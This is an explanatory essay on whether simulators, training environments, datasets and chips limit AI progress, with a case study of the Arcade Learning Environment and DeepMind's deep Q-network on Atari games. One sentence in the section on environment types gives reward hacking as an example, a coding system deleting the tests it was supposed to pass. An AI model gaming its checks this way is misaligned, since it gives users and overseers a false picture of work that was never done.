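# Simulators, training environments and robot data as limits on progress in AI

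## What is a training environment, and what would it mean for one to hold back AI?

A training environment is whatever an AI system acts in while it learns, such as a video game, a simulated robot body, a copy of a website, or a real kitchen with a robot arm. The system takes an action, the environment returns an observation and usually a score, and over many attempts the actions that lead to higher scores become more likely. Researchers call this trial-and-error training reinforcement learning, or RL. Deep RL, which uses neural networks, has produced systems that matched or beat strong human players at Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft 2. Engineers also use RL to teach robots to walk, and since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have used it to train language models on mathematics, programming and office software.

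The internet already has enormous quantities of text and pictures for other kinds of training, but someone has to build most environments, or buy the robot. Several people in the field have concluded that a lack of environments now limits AI progress more than a lack of chips or ideas does. Whether they are right depends on what an environment provides that nothing else can.

### The reinforcement learning loop

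A guest adjusting an unfamiliar hotel shower goes through the whole loop. She feels the water (the observation) and turns the tap a little (the action), which changes the temperature of the water in the pipe (the next state). Comfort is the reward, and a scald is a negative reward. Her rule for how far to turn the tap, given what she feels, is the policy, which in an AI system is usually a neural network. One shower from start to finish is a rollout, or episode. She can't yet feel the effect of the turn she made five seconds ago, because that water is still in the pipe. In most environments, as in this one, the state contains more than the observation shows.

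Training searches for the policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. The environment supplies the starting state, the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, and the reward. A robot's motors and sensors are also part of the environment, since the policy can only send commands to the motors and read data from the sensors.

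*OpenAI Gym* (2016) reduced all this to a few lines of code that any environment could share. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, describe its maintained successor, which has two main commands. "Reset" puts the environment in a starting state, and "step" carries out one action and returns the new observation and the reward. Small choices in how these commands are implemented change what a system learns. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing game. If the race ends at the last lap, the best policy may cross the line so fast that the car would crash a moment later, because nothing after the finish affects the score. If the program only stops the simulation at that point, and the learning algorithm still counts the score that would have followed, the learned policy is slower and safer. The shared interface makes it easy to swap one environment for another but,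 as AI Engineer's *RL Environments and Simulators* notes, it does not make the environments equivalent.

### Why recordings are a weaker teacher

Suppose the guest had instead found a notebook in which earlier guests had recorded every turn of the tap and the temperature that followed. Learning from a fixed dataset like this is called offline RL, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it when exploring is expensive, dangerous, slow or unethical. But if no earlier guest turned the tap hard to the left, the new guest can only guess what would happen and has no way to check. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls questions like this "what if" questions and points out that they are unavoidable, because a policy has to do something different from the recorded behaviour to do better than it.

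Errors also accumulate faster when a policy learns only from recordings. Levine and colleagues cite a result from Ross and others (2011) about a policy that copies a recorded expert and errs with probability ε per step in situations like the recorded ones. Over a task of H steps, the best possible guarantee on the number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can take the policy into situations the expert never met, where it keeps making mistakes. If the policy can act during training and the expert then labels the situations it reaches, the guarantee improves to Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bounds are ten mistakes per attempt and one mistake per ten attempts respectively, ignoring a constant in both. These are worst cases, and they concern copying an expert, which is easier than finding a good policy from scratch.

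*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) shows the same thing in an experiment without an expert. One network played an Atari game and learned from its own play. A second network of the same design received the same training examples in the same order but never chose an action. Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn well from data that were good enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two networks ranked different actions first in more than three quarters of situations, on average. In a harsher version, the researchers copied a partly trained network, froze the original and trained the copy on the original's play. The copy started out playing as well as the original but quickly got worse in all but the easiest games.

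Ostrovski and colleagues think this happens because a competent player rarely makes bad moves, so the recordings contain little about them. The passive network overrates some of these moves and can't correct the error by trying them. A larger store of past play slowed the decline but did not prevent it. They suspect that earlier, more favourable results with offline learning owed much to the size of the dataset, which held 200 million stored steps compared with their one million. Recordings may therefore partly replace an environment if they are numerous and varied enough, which matters most where acting is expensive.

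### Six kinds of environment

*Unity* (Juliani, Berges and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the environment, the space in which a system acts, from the simulator, the program that computes it. One simulator can run many environments, and its limits apply to all of them. DeepMind Lab, for instance, runs on the engine of the shooting game Quake III, so every task in it has a first-person view. *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence* (Ward, Bolt and colleagues, 2020) gives such restrictions as the reason for building DeepMind's environments in Unity, a commercial game engine.

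The grades below are rough, and individual environments differ a good deal within each kind.

| Environment | Speed | Running many copies | Realism | Quality of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated game | Far above real time | Very easy | Exact as a game, remote from physical life | High: the game keeps score |
| Game engine | Often above real time; rich graphics slow it | Easy, at a cost in computing | Good pictures, simplified physics | High if the designer writes a good rule |
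| Physics simulator | Far above real time for simple bodies | Very easy | Fair for motion, weaker for contact | High: the program holds every position |
| Software sandbox | As fast as the software runs | Fairly easy | High when it contains the real program | Good for testable work, poor for matters of taste |
| Physical world | Real time | Hard: each copy is another machine | Complete | Often poor: a sensor or a person must judge |
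| Learned model | Depends on the size of the network | Easy, given enough chips | Limited by its training recordings | Uncertain: the outcome is itself a prediction |

Faster environments are usually less realistic. Software sandboxes partly avoid this tradeoff, because a system meant to repair code can practise on real code. The terms are used differently for sandboxes, however. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in this business for the research institute Epoch AI, use "environment" for the application and the actions it allows, and "task" for an instruction together with its grader. The grader is the program, model or person that scores the attempt. One imitation of Excel may have hundreds of tasks.

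The last column gets less attention than it should. An emulator can read the score from the game's memory, and a line of code in a physics simulator can check whether the cup is on the shelf. In a real kitchen, a person has to check. Even an exact score may reward the wrong thing. For example, a coding system could delete the tests it was supposed to pass. Practitioners call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the work the score was meant to measure.

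### How long practice takes

The first two columns of the table combine into a formula:

time on the clock = hours of practice needed ÷ (number of copies × speed-up over real time)

Suppose a skill takes 10,000 hours of practice. One robot running day and night needs about 14 months. A hundred robots need 100 hours, or about four days. A thousand simulated copies, each running at ten times real speed, need one hour.

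Actual figures can be even more lopsided. *EnvPool* (Weng, Lin and colleagues, 2022) ran Atari games on a single machine with 256 processor cores and reached about a million frames a second. The original console draws 60 frames a second, so the machine produced as many frames as nearly 17,000 consoles and would get through 10,000 hours of play in about 36 minutes. A laptop with 12 cores managed about 49,000 frames a second and would take roughly 12 hours. These tests ran only the games, with random actions. Training is slower because a network has to choose each action and then learn from it.

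Running more copies of an environment does not necessarily raise output in proportion. In the same tests, the large machine produced about 428,000 Atari frames a second when every copy had to wait for the slowest before the next step, and about 891,000 when the program didn't wait. Extra copies also don't shorten any single rollout, so a million copies running for one second each would never finish a ten-minute task.

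Better algorithms can reduce the top line of the formula. An algorithm that needs half the practice saves as much time as doubling the number of robots. Sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of interaction, has often been poor. Juliani and colleagues say that modern algorithms need up to billions of samples. At ten decisions a second, one robot would take more than three years to make a billion decisions.

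In the formula, more chips allow more copies and more speed, so the limits set by environments and by chips partly overlap. When a simulator already exists but runs slowly, the shortage is one of computing. Chips alone do not supply the tasks, the physics or the grader, and the formula does not account for these either. A thousand copies of one task still provide only one task to learn from, and 10,000 hours of practice under the wrong physics may be worth very little on a real robot.

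### Paradigms and gates

The strong form of the argument about environments concerns paradigms, meaning shared ways of building systems that many groups adopt and refine. Deep RL on games was one, and training a network on internet text and then adjusting it for conversation is another. A record score or a victory over a champion is a result within a paradigm, and such results can come from effort alone.

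In a post reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, sorts recent training paradigms by what each one needed. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, needed internet text, and fine-tuning needed conversations written by contract workers. He says the current era of reinforcement learning (RL) needs environments. At the end of the same year, he described RL on automatically checkable rewards as the major new stage of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). Richard Sutton, a founder of RL, and David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, propose a larger shift, in which AI systems would move beyond human data and learn from their own interactions (Amii, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, 2025).

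Environments are a gate on an advance if a lack of them holds it back even though the other inputs are available. A paradigm can use environments heavily without their supply having determined when it arrived. A bakery, for example, always needs flour, water and an oven. But if the mill stops for a week, only flour is scarce, so its supply determines how much bread the bakery can make, and a second oven wouldn't help.

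Writers on environments slide between claiming necessity and claiming scarcity. Juliani and colleagues call challenging and scalable simulation platforms "essential" to the rapid development of deep RL. This claim of necessity is hard to dispute, though all of them worked at Unity Technologies, whose engine they recommend. Barber and Denain claim scarcity when they call making tasks and environments "a key bottleneck", arguing that computing used on poor ones risks being wasted. Their claim could be false even if Juliani and colleagues are right. Scarcity also comes in degrees, since a shortage that money can end in six months is a smaller obstacle than one that lasts ten years.

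### Three tests for a gate

History offers no controlled experiment in which one world gets the environment and another does not. Three questions do some of that work.

If the lack of an environment was holding back an advance, groups that already had the algorithms and the machines should have made that advance within a few years of the environment appearing. Quick success alone is weak evidence, though, because people tend to build environments for problems they think are nearly solvable. Juliani and colleagues describe a cycle in which new environments drive new algorithms, and better algorithms make the old environments too easy and create demand for harder ones.

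If an environment existed for many years before an advance came, that is strong evidence that something else was missing. According to AI Engineer's history of the subject, the compiler for SIMULA, a language for simulating processes and queues, was in operation by January 1965. Deep RL arrived almost half a century later, so a lack of computer simulation as such can hardly have held it back. Someone who thinks environments were the limit can reply that the right kind of simulation was still missing. That reply is fair only if they define "right" without looking at when the success came; otherwise they could explain any delay by saying the environment was wrong.

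Whether a training environment holds back AI depends partly on whether another input can replace it. The formula shows two possible substitutes, a more sample-efficient algorithm and more computing, and recorded data and learned models are two others. Levine and colleagues observe that if researchers could simply train policies on stored data, many hand-built simulators would probably be unnecessary. They read the popularity of simulators in robotics as a sign that these offline methods fall short. The results from passive networks on Atari also suggest this, though only for one family of algorithms and a modest amount of stored data. The price of a substitute matters as much as whether one exists, because a substitute that costs a hundred times more would remove the limit for the richest groups but not for most others.

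The case that the lack of an environment held back an advance is strong when the advance came soon after the environment, no idle years preceded it, and every substitute was poor or very expensive. If only the first condition holds, faster computers could also explain the timing by having made both the environment and the advance possible at about the same time.

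## Do advances in AI follow new data more than new ideas?

The argument about environments is a special case of an older one about data. In 2016 the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested, in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, that progress in AI had been limited mostly by a lack of training data, while the algorithms it needed had already been published but were not being used. He worked out the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each of six famous advances.

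| Advance | Algorithm and its age | Dataset and its age |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 years | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts, 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese into English, 2005 | Statistical machine translation, 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens from web and news pages, same year |
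| Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 years | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sites, 1 year |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects almost as well as people, 2014 | Convolutional neural network, 25 years | ImageNet, about 1.5 million labelled pictures, 4 years |
| DeepMind matches people on 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 years | Arcade Learning Environment, over 50 games, 2 years |

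At the time of a breakthrough, the algorithm was on average about 18 years old and the dataset less than three. Wissner-Gross cautiously concluded that datasets might have been the limiting factor, and that deliberately building good ones might speed up breakthroughs by an order of magnitude.

The last row doesn't quite belong with the others because the Arcade Learning Environment is an environment, not a set of recordings. Counting it as a dataset extends the claim to environments, but only one of the six cases is an environment.

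### What the dates can show

The ages depend on the starting point chosen. Wissner-Gross dates an algorithm from its earliest ancestor but often dates a dataset from its latest edition. He counts Watson's documents as one year old because they were updated in 2010, although Wikipedia opened in 2001. Counting from 2001 raises the average age of the datasets from 2.7 years to 4.2. He counts GoogLeNet's algorithm as 25 years old, although GoogLeNet built on AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Counting from AlexNet lowers the average age of the algorithms from 18 years to about 14. With both changes, the algorithms are still older on average, but the gap shrinks from about 15 years to about 10.

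A short gap between a dataset and an advance can also arise by chance. If a field adopts a new standard dataset every six years, an advance at a random time will come three years after the latest dataset on average, even if that dataset had nothing to do with the advance. The gap for an algorithm isn't shortened in this way, because it is measured from the algorithm's first publication.

A list of six successes also leaves out the failures. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on the data used in machine learning, describes one public repository that holds more than 500 datasets, most of them small. Nobody has counted how many of these, or of the thousands elsewhere, led to no advance. The chapter also observes that people often build datasets around an intuitive sense of a field's technical challenges, so they may build datasets, like environments, because success already looks close.

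The comparison also omits computing power, which is a serious gap in the case of chess. A six-year-old collection of grandmaster games is unlikely to explain Kasparov's defeat by Deep Blue, which ran on chips designed for the game. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites an analysis by Adamczewski that found hardware roughly twice as important as software in the historical progress of chess programs.

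### Sources that had been there for years

Jack Morris brought the argument up to date in 2025 in *There are no new ideas in AI*, an essay that Freethink reprinted. He lists four breakthroughs and ties each to the first large-scale use of a source of data:

- Deep neural networks learned from ImageNet.
- Language models built on the Transformer, a network design from 2017, learned from the text of the web.
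- Chatbots learned from people's judgments of which answers were good.
- Reasoning models learned from "verifiers", such as calculators and compilers, that can check an answer.

Morris says the mathematics was mostly available by the 1990s. Without AlexNet or the Transformer, some other design might have done the same job. He mentions researchers who spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a different kind of network, until it performed about as well as a Transformer trained on the same data. He takes this as a hint that each dataset limits what any method can learn from it. In a 2025 essay, Kevin Lu made a related argument that the internet is the decisive technology.

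I see a problem with the dates here.

Of the four sources, only ImageNet was new. Web text was plentiful long before 2018, programmers have had compilers since the 1950s, and people have always been available to judge a piece of writing. These three sources went unused for decades, which counts against them as evidence that advances follow new data. Morris's own wording suggests this too, since he writes that Transformers "unlocked" training on the internet.

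Compilers probably couldn't be used to train language models effectively until the models were competent. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, says that reinforcement learning on language models began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. A system that never writes a working program can learn little from a compiler. Millidge counts this as largely a success of data, since better data had made the models competent. That is reasonable, but it means that verifiers such as compilers became useful only at the end of a series of developments that didn't begin with a newly available source of data.

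Morris's claim that another design would have worked is also only partly right. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one piece at a time. Anson Ho reports in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computing to reach the same result at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶. The disadvantage grows with scale, so a field limited to LSTMs could have learned from the internet only by using rapidly increasing amounts of computing. How much it would have needed is uncertain, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations and the researchers extrapolated to 10²³.

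### Ideas that waited for chips

Hardware and software could instead explain the long delay between an algorithm and the advance that uses it. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that a research idea often wins because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Deep learning is her main example. By 1989 researchers had convolutional networks and backpropagation, which calculates how each connection in a network should change. But their processors, CPUs, were poor at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks require, because data moved too slowly between processor and memory. Graphics chips, or GPUs, perform many simple multiplications at once. Engineers had developed them for video games and animation, and researchers started training neural networks on them in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores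 to train a network that classified cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

This is a cleaner comparison than any in Wissner-Gross's table because the task stayed the same while the chips changed. Repeating an earlier result took far less equipment with the new chips. Most researchers didn't have 16,000 cores, so that reduction could easily have determined whether they tried an idea.

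Hooker thinks the hardware lottery continues. Capsule networks, designed to handle rotated objects better, run reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion models, which may lose to Transformers because chip makers have optimized for Transformers. Nobody knows whether either idea would win on other hardware, and Hooker admits such counterfactuals are hard to test. Her historical cases, like Wissner-Gross's, are also ones whose outcomes are already known.

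### How a small dataset can shape a field

ImageNet arrived at about the time researchers were learning to use GPUs, so its timing fits both explanations. In *How small is big enough*, Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2025) argue that open labelled datasets allowed neural networks to realize their potential once computing power was no longer the main obstacle. Their main example is CIFAR-10, a much smaller dataset than ImageNet, made up of tiny pictures in ten categories and labelled mostly by graduate students in connection with a 2008 summer school. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading advocate of neural networks, supervised the work with two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Vinod Nair.

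CIFAR-10 was small enough that a researcher could test and improve a new design on a personal computer before taking it to ImageNet. Souza and colleagues name AlexNet as a design that benefited from this. They interviewed people involved, surveyed users of the dataset, and analysed 28,393 papers from 2010 to 2022 that trained models on open labelled datasets. Papers that used CIFAR-10 had a large early impact in academic citations, and patents still cite them more often.

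However, citations measure attention, and able researchers may choose popular datasets. Souza and colleagues picked CIFAR-10 because it was the most used dataset on a large index of machine-learning papers, so their study also started from a success. Krizhevsky, who helped make CIFAR-10, went on to build AlexNet. Because the people with the idea also made the data, it is hard to say which was limiting the other.

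The study is more convincing in its explanation that a dataset helps by making it easy to find out whether an idea works. Something similar happened in speech recognition. *Datasets* describes how the American defence research agency DARPA funded TIMIT, a collection of about five hours of speech from 630 people, and graded its research programme on shared tests. According to the linguist Kenneth Ward Church, researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

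A shared test doesn't determine which idea succeeds, though. Researchers introduced MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in 1998 to show what neural networks could do, but in the early 2000s a rival family of algorithms, kernel methods, had the top scores for a time. Neural networks weren't generally accepted until about a decade later, even though the dataset already existed. Hooker would attribute the delay to a lack of suitable chips, while Wissner-Gross could answer that small pictures of digits were the wrong data.

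### Why shares of progress don't reveal what started it

Erdil and Besiroglu tried to measure the contributions directly by fitting an equation to the published results of image-recognition models on ImageNet. In the equation, accuracy depends on computing, the number of training images, and the year, which stands in for better algorithms. To divide up the improvement from an old model to a new one, they replaced the old inputs with the new ones one at a time, in every possible order, and averaged the gain from each input. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), their summary for Epoch AI, attributes about 45% of progress to computing, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data.

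Data look unimportant here largely because the comparison starts with AlexNet, which was already trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, used the same amount of data, so the comparison attributes none of the improvement between the two to data.

The equation can't describe a world without the dataset either. It multiplies a term for computing by a term for data, each between 0 and 1. For AlexNet the fitted terms are about 0.71 and 0.86, which gives an accuracy of 61%. With a thousandth of the training images, or roughly one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the equation still predicts an accuracy of about 56%. No network of the time could have come close to that with so few images. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their model may fail far from the data they fitted, and conditions before a new approach begins are far from that data.

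The same limit applies to algorithms and chips. A decomposition attributes progress to whichever inputs changed most while an approach was already working, so an input that was indispensable at the start but stayed constant afterwards can receive a share of zero.

### Better data under the name of algorithms

Estimates of what drives progress in language models have probably understated the role of data. Researchers often label any progress that computing power doesn't explain "algorithmic", but Millidge argues that much of it comes from better data. He points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better, and he credits larger datasets aimed at the tasks people measure. Ho finds the argument plausible but isn't sure the numbers support it, since some studies that try to exclude synthetic data still show very fast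 progress.

As a test, Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of computing. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports a similar experiment. The experimenters took a public training recipe and a public text collection for each stage from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, better data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

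Multiplying these factors gives 44, but the reported gain from changing both together is 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. The experiment is also biased towards data, as the researchers acknowledge. Small models have little capacity and gain a lot from careful filtering, while many design improvements matter mainly because they keep very large training runs from breaking down.

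But some evidence from larger models points the same way. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia runs that each trained an eight-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using nearly 5,000 times as much computing as the podcast's largest runs. Changing only the dataset moved the average score from 53.2 to 60.1, a bigger difference than the paper's own improvement in network design made on the same benchmarks. This compares only one design change with three datasets, so it doesn't settle the general question, but it makes the podcast's result hard to dismiss as a quirk of small models.

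Better data in these experiments mostly meant a better selection from the web. Most of the text collections discussed in the podcast are subsets of the same archive, Common Crawl, which limits the gains from choosing more carefully. Morris's claim is about new sources, so the evidence for gradual gains from filtering doesn't test it. He guesses that the next source will be video or robots. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. A later essay, *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs* (Morris, 2025), proposes using reinforcement learning on ordinary web text, because Morris finds the current practice of adding many separate environments "messy and complicated". Video and web text already exist in enormous quantities and lack only a good way to learn from them, but somebody would still have to buy and run robots to collect most robot data.

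## Did the Arcade Learning Environment make deep reinforcement learning possible?

Only one of Wissner-Gross's six advances, DeepMind's success at Atari games, relied on an environment. A group centred on the University of Alberta introduced the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) in the summer of 2012. In December 2013 the London company DeepMind reported a deep neural network that had learned several of its games from the screen image. The gap of about a year and a half is weaker evidence than it seems that the environment was what had been missing, because most of the other things DeepMind needed were also new or newly affordable, and the emulator inside ALE was much older than ALE itself.

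### A games console as a laboratory

The Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, has a 1.19 MHz processor and 128 bytes of working memory. Its joystick and single button allow 18 actions. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced a platform built on Stella, an open-source emulator that imitates the console's hardware so the original games run unchanged.

The new part of the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) was a thin layer of software that turned each game into a reinforcement learning problem. It reads the score, gives the program any change in it as the reward, and detects when the game is over. Every game uses the same commands, so a program that has been learning Pong can start learning Space Invaders without modification. The console draws 60 frames a second, while ALE could produce up to 6,000. ALE can also save the exact state of a game and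 return to it later.

Saved states let a search program try a series of actions, rewind, and pick the best one. Bellemare and colleagues tested two such programs, which together beat every learning system on 49 of 55 games. But the programs needed about 15 seconds to choose each action, and an action lasted only a twelfth of a second, so a five-minute game took around 15 hours.

The learning systems used SARSA, an older reinforcement learning method, and estimated the value of an action as a weighted sum of hand-designed features, such as which colours appear in which part of the screen. After 5,000 practice games, they beat trivial players, which pressed buttons at random or kept repeating one action, on 40 of the 55 games. On some of the others, doing nothing worked best, as in tennis, where a player could avoid losing points by never serving.

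### How the deep Q-network learns

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues replaced the hand-designed features with a convolutional network that takes pixels as input. They called it a deep Q-network (DQN).

The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward a player can expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. A player who knew the true Q-values would only have to pick the highest one. Nobody can supply these values, but they must satisfy the Bellman equation:

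Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. In other words, the value of an action now equals the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Training pushes the network towards agreement with this equation:

1. The network receives the last four screens it has seen, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs a Q-value for every action.
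2. The program takes the action with the highest value or, some of the time, a random one. The share of random actions falls from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.
3. The emulator returns the reward and the next screen, and the program stores this step in a memory of the most recent million.
4. The program draws 32 stored steps at random and calculates a target for each, r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), using the network's own estimates for s′.
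5. It adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between each target and the network's current estimate.

Suppose that in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the network estimates the value of moving left at 2.0. The program moves left, a brick breaks for a reward of 1, and the best action on the next screen has an estimated value of 1.5. With γ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35, so the update raises the estimate for moving left a little. Over many updates, value spreads backwards from the moment a brick breaks to the earlier moves that made it possible.

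The targets come from the network being trained, so its errors can compound. Theorists had shown in the 1990s that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, which means that the estimates never settle.

DQN's main protection is the random draw in step 4, known as experience replay. Successive frames are nearly identical, and a policy that currently favours moving left will mostly produce experience from the left side of the screen. Random draws mix old situations with new ones and let the network learn from each step several times. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance deteriorated severely when DeepMind's researchers switched replay off. DeepMind's 2015 version of DQN also has a target network, a second copy of the network that calculates the targets. Its weights stay fixed for a set number of updates before the program replaces them with the current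 ones, so the targets don't shift after every update.

Mnih and colleagues tested the 2013 version on seven games. The human scores below are medians after about two hours of practice, and the other scores are averages.

| Game | Random play | Best linear learner | DQN | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
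| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| QBert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

The program used the same network and almost the same settings for every game. The exception was Space Invaders, where it looked at every third frame instead of every fourth, because the lasers blink and were invisible at the usual interval.

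In 2015 DeepMind reported results for DQN on 49 games. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29, on a scale where random play counts as zero. On Montezuma's Revenge, where a player may need thousands of actions to earn the first points, DQN scored zero and the human tester scored 4,367.

The figure of 29 depends on how the games begin. Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also tested DQN from positions taken from a human professional's games. By their scores, DQN reached the 75% mark on only 19 games, excluding Video Pinball, where the human did worse than random play from those positions.

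### Where the time went

For each game, the 2015 network trained on 50 million decisions, each lasting four frames, for a total of 200 million frames. The console runs at 60 frames a second, so it would need about 38 days to play them. ALE, at its full speed of 6,000 frames a second, would need about 9 hours.

Nair and colleagues reported that training took 12 to 14 days per game on a GPU. An emulator running at full speed would have taken about 3% of that time, and one running at a third of that speed would have taken little more than a day. Most of the rest was spent running the network to choose actions and training it on the results.

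As a separate check, Mnih and colleagues report in their 2013 paper that 50,000 updates took roughly half an hour, or about 28 a second. Their algorithm makes one update per decision, and each decision covers four frames, so the game advanced at about 111 frames a second, less than 2% of the speed ALE could reach.

Once the emulator existed, computing power limited the pace of progress. Nair and colleagues cut training time sharply by adding machines. Their system, Gorila, ran 100 copies of the game alongside 100 learners and overtook DQN's best scores on 38 of the 49 games within 36 hours. Every extra copy of the game came with an extra learner, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The extra learners probably account for most of the speedup, since a single copy of the emulator had been running far below its maximum speed, but the 100 copies also supplied more varied experience.

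Training DQN on real Atari consoles would have been slower, but not impossibly slow. Play alone would have taken 38 days per game, roughly three times as long as DQN took on a GPU. With 49 consoles, DeepMind could in principle have finished a single run of every game in under six weeks. In practice, it would also have needed a way to press the buttons and read the score, and time for the many failed runs that researchers need before a good one.

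Speed mattered more as learning algorithms became faster. NVIDIA's *Doing more with more recent achievements in large scale deep reinforcement learning* reports that A3C, a 2016 algorithm that ran on 16 processor threads without a GPU, took about 16 hours for 200 million frames. That is almost 3,500 frames a second, as many as 58 consoles would produce. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first system to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard set. It needed nearly 80 billion frames, which one console would take more than 40 years to play.

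### Would it have happened without ALE?

Reinforcement learning with a neural network had already succeeded once. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a network with one hidden layer, learned backgammon by playing against itself and reached the level of the best human players. Researchers then tried the same approach on chess, Go and checkers, with less success.

All of these games had an environment. A short program can compute the next position in chess perfectly, millions of times over. Mnih and colleagues write that the failures led to a widespread belief that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore. This belief and the results on divergence turned most of the field towards linear methods.

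The main parts of DQN were also old. Q-learning dates from 1989, a proof that it converges in simple cases from 1992, and experience replay from 1993. The Stella emulator, which could have served as a training environment, appeared in the mid-1990s, more than 15 years before ALE.

ALE added the score and reset command that an emulator needs to become a training environment, but this layer was small compared with the emulator itself. Naddaf, one of ALE's creators, had already tested learning methods on Atari games by 2010. A group that believed in neural networks could probably have written a similar layer in 2000, but few groups believed in them then, and experiments on the computers of the time would have produced few encouraging results.

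The newest part was fast code for convolutional networks on GPUs. Mnih and colleagues took theirs from the 2012 work on AlexNet, and they cropped the Atari screen to a square only because that code expected square images. They say TD-Gammon's success 20 years earlier prompted them to ask what better hardware and modern networks could add. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, also credits GPU power with the 2013 result. He recalls that people in games research had thought neural networks too slow and inaccurate, and that many students who tried them anyway had confirmed this in their theses. The 2015 training would have taken about four months per game on a processor ten times slower than DeepMind's.

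Later work showed that GPUs weren't strictly necessary for scores like DQN's, which complicates this argument for chips. A3C needed no GPU, and in 2016 Liang and others matched DQN on many games with Blob-PROST, a linear method that relied on better hand-designed features. But both methods came after DQN had shown that such scores were possible.

Success came soon after ALE's release, which fits the idea that a lack of environments was holding the field back, but researchers had left the Stella emulator unused for years before that, which counts heavily against it. They also had substitutes. Mnih and colleagues mention earlier work that combined neural networks with Q-learning to control simple physical devices from camera images, and board games were always available. Without ALE, DeepMind would most likely have written its own interface to Stella or chosen another set of games. That might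 have delayed it by months, or perhaps a year or two. This is a guess, but a wait for affordable computing could easily have been much longer.

### What the shared benchmark added

Mnih and colleagues could have trained DQN with just an emulator and a private interface, but it would have taken longer to convince other people that DQN mattered. Earlier researchers had published scores on the same games, so Mnih and colleagues could compare their results directly with those scores.

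The games also came from commercial designers, who did not have Q-learning in mind. A researcher who invents both a method and its test can fit one to the other, even unintentionally. To reduce this risk further, Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others, drawn at random from 123 suitable titles. The first seven games DeepMind used were a less independent test, because its researchers chose them and three came from the original tuning set. DeepMind largely answered that objection in 2015 by testing on 49 games.

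Keeping results on ALE comparable proved difficult. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that hundreds of papers had used ALE, often under different rules. Some researchers ended a practice game when the player lost a life, and others when the whole game was over. Some tuned their settings on all the games, or on each game separately. Researchers also commonly reported the best policy found at any point in training, which hides when a system learns to play well and then collapses. DeepMind's original DQN results came from a single training run per game.

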